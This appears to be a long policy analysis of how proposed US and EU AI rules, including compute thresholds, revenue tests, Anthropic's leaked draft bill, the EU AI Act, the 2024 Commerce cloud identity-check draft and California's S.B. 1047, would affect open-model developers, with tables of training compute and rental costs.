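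The ideas come from a framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. Under the framework, a developer has duties only if it trains models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as above these thresholds.

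Sacks criticised the draft as too broad, predicting that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he added on 30 November that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs was about a hundredth of the compute used for leading models, so the costs would reach smaller firms and independent developers.

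He has a good point about the compute line, but the revenue test removes most of the problem. A university or volunteer group that trained a model above 10^25 FLOP would have no duties under the June framework, and under the leaked draft it should avoid the heavier ones. Anthropic's head of state and local policy, Cesar Fernandez, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED replied that a handful could, because a competitive model now takes billions of dollars to develop. The framework's spending test would cover such a startup before it had customers. But if outside evaluation cost $10 million a year, it would add at most 1% to a research budget of $1 billion, which would hardly keep anyone out.

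The burden would be heavier for a medium-sized company. A rival might earn $600 million a year from AI and spend $300 million a year on it. Anthropic's framework would make this company hire an evaluator if its models were large enough, but the FRONTIER Act would not require an audit, because the company would have spent less than $1 billion over three years. An evaluator costing $10 million a year would take 1.7% of the company's revenue and about 0.015% of Anthropic's, which was on course for $65 billion a year in August. This gap is the best evidence in Anthropic's proposals for Sacks's theory, although a cost of 1.7% seems unlikely to close a company.

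Anthropic didn't invent tests based on a company's size. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper had argued that a company's total spending on AI research or compute would be a better trigger for regulation than the features of one model. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes a June 2026 House draft with revenue tests of $50 million and $500 million.

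Safety advocates objected that Anthropic's draft bill was too weak. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act because it would let evaluators certify themselves instead of requiring a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a laboratory could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

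The critics also thought the draft made it too hard to stop a dangerous model. To block one, the Commerce Department would have to show an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) also reports this test. California's law and Rep. Trahan's office's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) use the same numbers to define a catastrophic risk. Critics objected more to the procedure. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

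The draft would also stop states from making their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation. It gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten these rules later. Hashim did find that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on security and on models that escape their developer's control.

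Sacks and the safety advocates can't both be entirely right about what the draft would cost. If evaluators competed to sell the cheapest and least demanding audit, small rivals could buy one too, so the rule would do little to keep them out.

The draft also would have required less of Anthropic than the company's own public framework. In the framework, Anthropic had suggested licensing evaluators, rating them and assigning some of them at random, so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one. It had also said that Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the toughest measures in the framework. The court-order requirement was less surprising, because the framework had listed it as an option.

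Cimino replied that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted and that the company would revise the wording on state laws. He defended giving the courts a serious role because the power to halt a model can be abused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that the government has to be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue afterwards. He thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first.

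Anthropic had recent reason to fear arbitrary decisions, because the Trump administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to its Fable 5 model in June. Self-protection explains the draft better than a plan to exclude competitors does. It is also closer to the weak regulation that the experts in Wei's study feared. None of the draft's reported duties would determine who may rent chips.

### Self-interest on both sides

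A rule can suit the company that proposes it and still be right. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, endorsed international limits on these gases, which damage the ozone layer. DuPont was developing substitutes that it could sell once governments restricted CFCs. The limits were good for DuPont, and the ozone layer is recovering. But officials had evidence about the ozone layer that didn't come from DuPont. Officials today have less independent evidence about what frontier models can do, which is a good reason to pay for outside testing.

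Nvidia and the other companies that signed the July 2026 letter have interests too, as do other opponents of the rules. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Mistral, and Sacks invests in technology startups.

Critics on the left suspect the largest companies of forming a cartel. In September 2026, Amodei suggested that the leading firms should be allowed to coordinate on slowing down. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) uses the word "cartelization" for a standards organisation that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reportedly setting up. An agreement to slow down could save these companies a lot of money. It would also give them a new reason to want limits on open developers, who could otherwise catch up while the leaders waited. The details of any such agreement would therefore matter more to open developers than the revenue test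 in Anthropic's draft.

### How to tell capture from sincere advice

It is hard to tell whether incumbents are sincere, and even sincere advice can lead to regulatory capture. Engineers who have spent years testing models one way may honestly believe that everyone should use their method, but a rule based on their advice could still exclude a rival with a better one.

It is more useful to compare a company's public requests with its private ones. Outsiders can do this for Anthropic's draft only because somebody leaked it. If congressional offices published the bill text that companies sent them, outsiders could check for missing safeguards or exemptions without waiting for a leak.

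A company that wanted to keep rivals out would seek amendments that lowered the revenue test or made open developers responsible for copies they can't control. Anthropic has so far supported exemptions for small companies, which is evidence against that motive. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic backed a bill that delayed its own models and exempted every smaller developer.

Altman's reversal is hard to fit into the theory. He asked for licences in 2023, when Congress was nowhere near passing them, and by 2025 he opposed requiring approval before release. OpenAI had more to gain from a barrier in 2025, because DeepSeek had released cheap open models that competed with its own. Perhaps his request was sincere and he later changed his mind about the risks, or perhaps he wanted good publicity and never expected to have to get a licence. Neither explanation involves a serious attempt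 to shut out competitors.

Once a rule is in force, researchers can study how companies behave near its threshold. If the rule is a burden, some companies should keep their revenue or training compute just below the threshold, and fewer new companies should grow past it. The larger companies covered by the rule might also raise their prices. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so researchers could start now, but so few companies are near its thresholds that one merger could change the result.

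## Which developers thresholds and exemptions would catch

Most of the rules and bills described so far take effect at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and few open developers have trained a model with that much compute. Meta passed the lower threshold in 2024 and DeepSeek came within 3% of it in 2026, but no university, non-profit or volunteer group discussed here has reached it. A compute rule with either threshold would not apply to most small open developers, at least for now.

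### What the thresholds cost in chips and money

At 40% utilisation, one H100 does:

0.4 × 10^15 × 3,600 seconds = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP an hour

Dividing 10^26 by that figure gives about 69 million chip-hours. Their cost varies by month. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026 as demand exceeded supply. In mid-October 2026, completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

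| Training run | H100 chip-hours | At $2 an hour | At $2.74 | At $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $139 million | $190 million | $245 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | $14 million | $19 million | $25 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | 690,000 | $1.4 million | $1.9 million | $2.5 million |
| 10^23 FLOP | 69,000 | $140,000 | $190,000 | $250,000 |

These figures are slightly too low. The same calculation gives 26 million chip-hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model, but Meta reported 30.8 million. For DeepSeek's V3 it gives 2.3 million, but DeepSeek reported 2.8 million. The figures also leave out salaries, data and failed experiments.

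### Where open models fall

Most open developers publish enough to apply the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those active parameters count. DeepSeek kept this design for its newest models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The larger one, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which DeepSeek says 49 billion are active. It learned from 33 trillion tokens, as The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports, so its main training run took:

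6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

*Kimi K2* (2025) has the same details for a model from Moonshot. *K2-Horizon* (2026) has them for six models, unrelated to Moonshot's, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. The estimate for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 comes from Epoch AI.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Rent at $2.74 an hour |
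|---|---|---|---|
| *Threshold in several US texts* | | *10^26* | *$190 million* |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | $72 million |
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | Nvidia | 1.8 × 10^25 | $34 million |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Moonshot | Probably above 10^25 | Probably above $19 million |
| *EU AI Act, "systemic risk"* | | *10^25* | *$19 million* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | DeepSeek | 9.7 × 10^24 | $18 million |
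| Apertus 70B (2025) | Swiss universities | 6 × 10^24 | $11 million |
| K2-Horizon 32B (2026) | MBZUAI | 4.3 × 10^24 | $8 million |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | OpenAI | 3 × 10^24 | $6 million |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Moonshot | 3 × 10^24 | $6 million |
| K2-Horizon 375B (2026) | MBZUAI | 2.4 × 10^24 | $5 million |
| OLMo 2 32B (2025) | Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit | 1.3 × 10^24 | $2.5 million |
| *EU AI Act, "general-purpose" model* | | *10^23* | *$190,000* |
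| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Volunteers | 6 × 10^22 | $110,000 |
| s1 (2025) | Stanford and others | 10^19, for the adaptation only | $19 |

Kimi K3's place in the table is partly a guess. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion active parameters. If K3 was trained on the same 15.5 trillion tokens as K2, its main training run would have taken 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a post on the engineering blog codepointer, reports that Moonshot also had the model practise tasks inside 51 million small virtual machines. The rule of thumb does not count that training.

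DeepSeek-V4-Pro may exceed the EU's threshold too. The AI Act counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for producing synthetic training data as well as the main training run, and another 3% on top of the main run would put the model over. Crossing the threshold would not make it more dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts this as a general weakness of thresholds, since most risks rise gradually and a threshold is a sharp cutoff.

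Which developers a rule catches also depends on whether it counts compute per model or per customer. MBZUAI's largest run is less than half the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the main runs for its six models add up to about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If a cloud company totalled each customer's chip-hours, as Egan and Heim proposed, a group like this would be close to 10^25 FLOP before counting any experiments.

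Every model in the table falls below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Even if each developer's total usage were four times its final training run, the top of Egan and Heim's range, only Meta's project would have crossed it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, whose weights Elon Musk promised in August 2025 to publish, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is above the threshold, but xAI is not a small developer.

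The objection becomes serious at 10^24 FLOP, because that threshold would cover the Swiss universities, MBZUAI and the Allen Institute. Some people do want thresholds that low, but for international treaties rather than a US licence. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing such treaties, four of which give numbers. The strictest, from a team led by Aaron Scher, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and license or monitor those above 10^22, a size that costs about $19,000 in rented computing time. It would also regulate clusters starting at about 16 H100s, the number the s1 team used.

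### Why the answer keeps changing

In June 2024, *Almost half of large-scale models have published, downloadable weights* (Cottier, You and Martemianova, 2024) counted 84 large downloadable models, most of them trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Most of the strongest newer models in the table took ten times as much compute. Moonshot's training runs have grown especially fast. Even if K3 was trained on the same amount of text as K2 a year earlier, it would have taken more than three times as much compute, and two more years at that pace would bring the company to 10^26 FLOP. The universities' training runs have grown much less, if at all. MBZUAI's biggest run in 2026 was smaller than the Swiss one in 2025.

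A fixed compute threshold will catch many more developers if the industry keeps growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The increase is much more certain than its size, since the range for 2027 ran from about 10 to about 80 models, depending mainly on investment.

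The cost of reaching a threshold has not fallen as steadily as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, because renting an H100 became more expensive in 2026. SemiAnalysis reported early that year that chips available to rent without a long contract had sold out. Newer chips do more work per hour, so they may bring the cost down again.

Better algorithms matter more than rents. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took less than half as much compute as GPT-4 and is far more capable. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The EU's negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 in December 2023. At that rate, they would have to cut it to about 4 × 10^23 by December 2026 to keep catching models of the same ability. That much compute would cost roughly $840,000 to rent, and the lower threshold would catch every model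 in the table that a university or non-profit trained from scratch.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that regulators be able to revise thresholds quickly. The concern it raises about better algorithms is a reason to lower thresholds, but Epoch's projections are a reason to raise them.

Lowering the threshold far enough to stop misuse of small models would probably be a mistake. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for several harmful campaigns with the compute used in ordinary business and academic work, and found that the two overlap. The compute for a single academic experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. A threshold low enough to stop propagandists would therefore also stop many graduate students.

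People who adapt models use so little compute that almost no threshold would catch them directly. Even MBZUAI's final round of fine-tuning for its flagship model, which was large by academic standards, used 330 billion tokens, or about 5 × 10^22 FLOP and $90,000 in compute rental. But a badly drafted rule could catch these developers by adding the original model's compute to theirs. Under such a rule, a student who spent $19 adapting Llama 3.1 would count as the developer of a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

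### Is compute a good measure of danger?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out the case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). More compute generally makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested, and outsiders can check the figure against billing records. Using less compute to avoid the rule usually produces a worse model, which discourages evasion. A high threshold also spares most poorer developers.

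They proposed using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and then giving more weight to tests of the model itself when deciding what a developer must do.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the best-known reply, the same year. She argued that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, which was trained a year earlier with about five times as much compute. Better data can improve a model without a larger training run, and so can letting it reason for longer or use tools after training. She expected fixed thresholds to become obsolete soon, and suggested thresholds that change over time, combined with other measures of risk.

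To check one of its methods, Epoch AI hid the known compute of several models and estimated it from their benchmark scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Compute varies enormously between models, so an error of that size means compute and benchmark scores are fairly closely linked, which supports Heim and Koessler for models of similar age. But the estimate for DeepSeek-V2, an unusually efficient open model, was 4.6 times too high. Hooker is right about models like that one and about comparisons between years. The test covered only a handful of models, so it doesn't show how common such exceptions are.

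Later work mostly accepts compute thresholds as a filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk", less direct than a model's abilities, but says it is useful because it is easy to measure. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) says thresholds are still useful for identifying models at the training stage, but that none of the rules it examined imposes duties based on the compute used to run a finished model. Someone could therefore get more out of a model below the threshold by running it longer on each task, and those rules would not count the extra compute.

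According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, US and British approaches all rely on self-reported figures from developers, with no independent technical check. Open developers would find it harder to misreport than closed ones, since anyone can count the parameters in a published model. For many closed models, Epoch had to infer the compute from test results.

How much these faults matter to an open developer depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. If a crude filter selects a harmless model for testing, the developer loses some time and money. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a harsher arrangement, in which only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier models, and access to the latest chips could depend on joining. It treats 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny.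 Under that arrangement, misclassifying a harmless model could deny its developer the latest chips, so regulators would need a much better measure than anyone has.

### The EU's rules

The AI Act's thresholds only determine which duties apply when a developer puts a model on the European market. The Act does not control access to compute, so developers can train models of any size without permission, and cloud companies don't have to verify their customers' identities.

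A model that handles a wide range of tasks and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train will probably count as "general-purpose", according to Hugging Face's guide, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*. Its developer must keep technical documents for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. An open-source developer is exempt from the first two requirements but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

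To qualify for the EU's exemption, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that forbid commercial use or limit the number of users. Apertus fits these terms well, but Meta's Llama licence would not qualify because it makes companies with more than 700 million monthly users ask for permission. Atkinson's proposed exemption for researchers would have required a non-commercial licence, so a project could hardly qualify for both exemptions.

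The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes at 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, even if it shares the weights freely. According to Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, the developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks, but may argue that its model exceptionally poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so falling 3% short would not guarantee that DeepSeek avoids these duties.

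The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine of €15 million would be trivial for Meta, but it is more than the estimated cost of renting the computing power to train Apertus.

Developers who adapt existing models are unlikely to be caught. Under the guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or $24 million in rented compute. The s1 team used about a millionth of that.

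The Commission must update the 10^25 threshold when technology makes it out of date, and it can do so without a vote of the full Parliament. Out-Law reported that DeepSeek's rise in early 2025 had already started discussions about the threshold.

### Ways to spare open developers

| Approach | Who still bears the duty | What goes unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP | Developers of the largest models, and more of them each year | Strong models trained with less compute |
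| A threshold at a tenth of the largest training run | The few companies near the frontier | Models that would have been at the frontier a year or two earlier |
| A revenue or spending test | Rich companies, whether their models are open or closed | Powerful models from developers with little income |
| An exemption for universities and non-profits | Companies, including small startups | Theft or misuse of an exempt group's model |
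| The EU's open-source exemption | Everyone for copyright and data, and developers of systemic-risk models for all duties | Technical documents on smaller open models |
| Public compute | The agency that runs the machines | Models that people train elsewhere |

A threshold that rises with the size of the largest training run would keep the number of regulated developers small. In Epoch AI's central projection, about 11 notable models released in 2030 would use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, compared with a running total of 235 models above a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP. But a model doesn't become safer because someone else has trained a bigger one, and officials would have to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret.

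Kimi K3 is the hardest case for both kinds of threshold. A threshold set at a tenth of Grok-3's compute would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than any model in the table used, and larger models may have been trained since Grok-3 came out in early 2025. K3 would probably fall below that threshold and below a fixed one at 10^26 FLOP. Yet it came fourth of 580 models in one independent ranking, according to codepointer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones, or six to seven months behind in hacking ability. A threshold high enough to spare all open developers would therefore exempt some models that are nearly as good as the ones it covers. Supporters of a licence can reasonably object to that, and open developers can reply that K3's weights are already public.

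Adding a revenue test to a compute threshold, as the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both do, better protects developers who have large models but little money. A university with a donated supercomputer would escape the heaviest duties, but Meta would still face them even though it gives its models away. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, might earn too little to meet a revenue threshold while publishing one of the world's strongest open models. According to The Decoder, it charges $3.48 per million tokens of output for V4-Pro, against $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A test based on spending would be more likely to catch DeepSeek, if an American agency could get a Chinese company's accounts.

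An exemption for universities and non-profits would be simple to explain but easy to abuse. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, and a non-profit foundation still controls it, so the exemption would need to take into account any company that uses or sells the model. It would not cover Prime Intellect, the startup that organised INTELLECT-1, even though the contributors were volunteers. American lawmakers would also have to decide whether foreign universities counted. Including them would exempt MBZUAI and Chinese universities, while excluding them would require the Swiss team behind Apertus to comply. The AI Act more narrowly excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, which does not help a university that publishes its model for everyone.

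Governments could also provide the chips. The Swiss state did this for Apertus, and the US National Science Foundation has run a pilot since 2024 that gives researchers time on public and donated machines. Developers would then pay no rent and avoid much of the separate paperwork, because a supercomputing centre already asks applicants who they are and what they want to train. As the compute provider, the centre would check their identity when awarding the grant. With the 4,096 chips used to train Apertus, a team could reach 10^25 FLOP in about ten weeks at 40% utilisation.

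Public chips are scarce, and a committee decides who gets them. EleutherAI was not a legal entity in 2021, so it might have struggled to apply. A government that pays for the chips can also attach conditions to the grant, such as requiring the team to keep its weights private.

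## What the Commerce Department and California tried to require in 2024

In 2024, the US Commerce Department and California both tried to require identity checks on compute customers, but neither measure took effect. The Commerce Department's draft rule would have made cloud companies verify every foreign customer, even a student on a free trial. California's S.B. 1047 would have required operators of very large clusters to check only customers who used more than $100 million worth of computing.

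### Two executive orders in one draft

The draft that BIS published on 29 January 2024 grew out of two executive orders with different aims. President Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. It targeted foreign hackers, who could move to new rented servers before investigators caught up, or rent through foreign resellers that might not record their customers' identities. In September 2021, BIS asked the public how to carry out the order and received 21 replies.

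In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added the requirement to report foreign training runs and told the Commerce Department to make sure that foreign resellers also checked customers' identities. BIS put all of these requirements into one draft rule.

This history explains why the identity checks had no minimum size while the training reports did. A hacker can launch an attack from a single server that costs a few dollars a month, so a small account may be as dangerous as a large one, but no small account can train a large model. BIS also refused to exempt small cloud companies because it thought hackers could use an unregulated company to attack the wider network.

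### What a cloud company would have had to do

The draft would have required every cloud company to have a written "customer identification program". The company would first have had to work out which customers were foreign, which meant collecting some details from everyone. The draft's definition of a US person included anyone located in the United States, so a German student in Boston would have counted as one. The other duties would have applied only if the customer or any of its beneficial owners was foreign.

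The company then had to verify each foreign customer, using documents or other methods of its choice, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. BIS expected this to take an employee 20 minutes on average. BIS decided against collecting national identity numbers because it thought this burdensome and unnecessary, whereas Egan and Heim's scheme would have required them for key people. Companies did have to record the IP address, date and time whenever a foreign customer logged in to use or manage the account.

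Companies would also have had to plan some form of redress for honest customers who failed the check. That partly addresses the complaint that rejected customers can't appeal, although each company would have designed its own procedure.

Each year, the company would have certified to BIS that its programme was up to date. It would also have reported how many customers it had, named its foreign resellers and given details of any foreign accounts it had failed to verify, including when it would close them. The company would have kept its records of verified customers and shared them only if law enforcement asked, so BIS would not have received a list.

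The draft's harshest power, largely separate from its identity checks, would have let the Commerce Secretary bar or restrict accounts for a foreigner who repeatedly used American servers for cyberattacks, or for everyone in a country where a significant number of people did so. Each ban could last a year, and the Secretary could renew it. An open-source developer in such a country might have lost access to American clouds without doing anything wrong, though the Secretary first had to consider the effect on legitimate business. Training a large model was not by itself a reason for a ban.

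### Reports on foreign training runs

A cloud company had 15 days to report that a foreign customer was using it, or planned to use it, to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have covered:

- the customer's identity, contact details and source of payment
- the estimated number of operations, the dates of the training run and the type of chip
- how the customer would protect the finished weights, and any serious thefts or leaks in the past four years.

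The company would have had to ask the customer for much of this, since billing records don't show how someone stores a model. It also couldn't have avoided reporting by not asking, because BIS defined "knowledge" to include deliberately ignoring the facts. In one of the draft's examples, an American company invests in a foreign startup and pays partly in computing credits. If the company has reason to believe that the startup will use the credits on a covered model, it has to report.

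The draft gave no figure for a "large" model. BIS planned to publish the technical conditions later and update them as the technology changed. Until then, the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order applied, but only to training on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second.

People who adapt open models had some reason to worry about those missing conditions. The draft's definition of training covered any process by which a model learns from data, and BIS suggested that it might define large models by the compute used to "pre-train" them, meaning the original training run. Together, these definitions could have led to a report on a foreigner who had only adapted someone else's very large model, though BIS could have prevented this when it wrote the conditions.

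### Exemptions and fines

A cloud company could have avoided the identity checks by running an "abuse deterrence" programme, in which it would watch for suspicious activity and respond by contacting the customer, suspending the account or calling the police. The Commerce Secretary would have decided whether the programme was good enough, after consulting defence, justice and intelligence officials. A company would have had a better chance of approval if it voluntarily helped police investigations or joined an industry group that shared data about attacks. The exemption would not have covered training reports.

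The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents American businesses, preferred these programmes to KYC checks because it thought good security practice would be more effective. The benefit is less clear for developers who value privacy, because the provider would no longer need to verify their identity but would monitor their activity more closely.

The maximum civil fine was $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Deliberate violations could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. A company that mishandled the check on a customer paying $5,000 risked a fine 50 times its revenue from that customer, which would have encouraged companies to turn away customers who seemed risky.

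### The cost estimates

BIS estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year in total. The range was so wide mainly because BIS didn't know how many companies the rule would affect. It could identify about 25 core cloud providers. For the upper limit, it added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the country, although it thought most of them didn't sell cloud services. The average cost per company would be about $11,000 a year at the low end and $93,000 at the high end.

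BIS estimated that an affected company would spend an average of 274 hours learning about the rule, writing its programme and putting it into practice, then 91 hours a year updating and certifying it. The initial work would take one person about seven weeks full-time, which would matter far more to a small hosting company than to Amazon. A reseller could reduce the work by adopting its supplier's programme.

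BIS's figures cover only American providers. They leave out the time customers would spend answering questions, the expenses of foreign resellers and any business lost to foreign clouds, and so omit the burdens that matter most to open developers.

If an employee costs $100 an hour, even the 20-minute check would have cost $33 per foreign customer, which is more than six months' revenue from a $5-a-month server. Free trials bring in no revenue to cover that cost. Some providers might therefore have stopped offering foreigners free trials and very small accounts, both of which students use.

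### What people told the department

Commenters in 2021 were more receptive than the later argument suggests. According to BIS, they generally supported identity checks, though most said the checks would be a burden and some expected skilled hackers to get round them. Others warned that restricting foreign accounts would send customers to foreign clouds.

Opposition was stronger in 2024. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) came from a trade group whose members are mostly small or medium-sized businesses, which would have had to write the same kind of know-your-customer programme as Amazon. The Chamber of Commerce asked the department to assess the costs for small businesses. It also wanted separate rules for hackers and for AI, because it considered each order too large and complex to share a consultation. Separate rules would also have helped open developers, because BIS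 could have given the AI rule a high threshold without weakening the rule against hackers.

The privacy objection is strongest against the login records. A foreign dissident running a server on an American cloud would have left a dated record of every login under a verified name. Companies would have had to keep these records from outsiders and from staff who didn't need them, but one stated purpose of keeping them was to help law enforcement obtain them.

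Civil-liberties and open-source groups were also pressing the department about open weights, because Biden's order had told it to study whether they needed restrictions. In March 2024 Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, led a joint letter to the Commerce Secretary defending open models. That July, while the department was proposing identity checks for foreign renters of compute, its telecommunications agency found that there was not yet enough evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead.

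### What became of the draft

The draft never became law. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025 in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and BIS had issued no final version by February 2026.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, which had called for the rule's training reports and duties on foreign resellers. His own 2021 order is still in effect. A presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026), dated 24 March, continued the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks and listed that order among the measures taken under it. The Commerce Department could therefore still finish the part of the rule that rests on the 2021 order. That part has no size threshold and would affect the most small developers. In November 2026 BIS used export controls, rather than this rule, to deal with foreigners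 who rent American chips.

### California's duties on cluster operators

S.B. 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, was mainly a safety bill for companies that develop the largest models. From early on, it also covered companies that supply computing power, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, an analysis for an Assembly committee, describes those suppliers' duties as "know your customer" requirements.

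The duties applied to anyone operating a "computing cluster", which the bill defined as a set of machines that are linked by data-centre networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, have a combined theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, and can be used to train AI. Reaching that speed would take 100,000 H100 chips at 10^15 operations per second each, or about 50,000 if officials counted the less precise arithmetic that the chip does twice as fast. Very few clusters were that large in 2024.

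The operator of even a huge cluster would have had to check customers only if they used compute "sufficient to train a covered model", according to the bill's summary, reproduced in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. A covered model took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices to train. At 40% utilisation, a customer would need all of a minimum-sized cluster for 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. Because the bill used market prices, computing on chips donated to a university still counted towards the $100 million threshold.

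The cost test would have mattered more as computing got cheaper. A run of 10^26 operations costs less than $100 million once an H100 rents for under $1.44 an hour, so a developer could then exceed the compute threshold without being covered by the bill. Officials could have changed the compute figure from 2027, but the $100 million test would have stayed. It would have protected small developers in the way Egan and Heim hoped regular reviews would.

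For a customer of that size, the operator needed written procedures to:

- record who the customer was, how it paid, its email address and telephone number, and its business purpose
- judge whether it intended to train a covered model
- confirm the details and repeat the judgement before each further use on that scale
- keep the internet addresses, dates and times of its logins
- keep records of all this for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
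- be able to shut down promptly any machines the customer was using to train or run models.

California's bill would have applied the same check to American and foreign customers. It did not require operators to identify beneficial owners, and they could have accepted a company's contact details instead of a named person's. So although California's records would have been kept longer than the Commerce Department's, they could have contained less about individuals.

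The shutdown clause would have required operators to be able to switch off a customer's machines, but it didn't say what should trigger a shutdown, who could order one or how the customer could object. A customer halfway through a $100 million training run would have wanted its contract to cover all three.

| | Commerce draft | S.B. 1047, as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Any US company renting out computing, and foreign resellers of its services | Operators of clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second |
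| Who is verified or checked | Foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners | Any customer using enough compute to train a covered model |
| Smallest account affected | A free trial | More than 10^26 operations, worth more than $100 million |
| Records kept for | Two years after the account closes or is last used | Seven years |
| What the government gets | Yearly certifications, and reports on large foreign training runs | Records, if the attorney general asks |
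| Maximum civil fine for a provider | $250,000 per violation, or twice the transaction if higher | $50,000 at first, then $100,000, with a $10 million cap on related violations |

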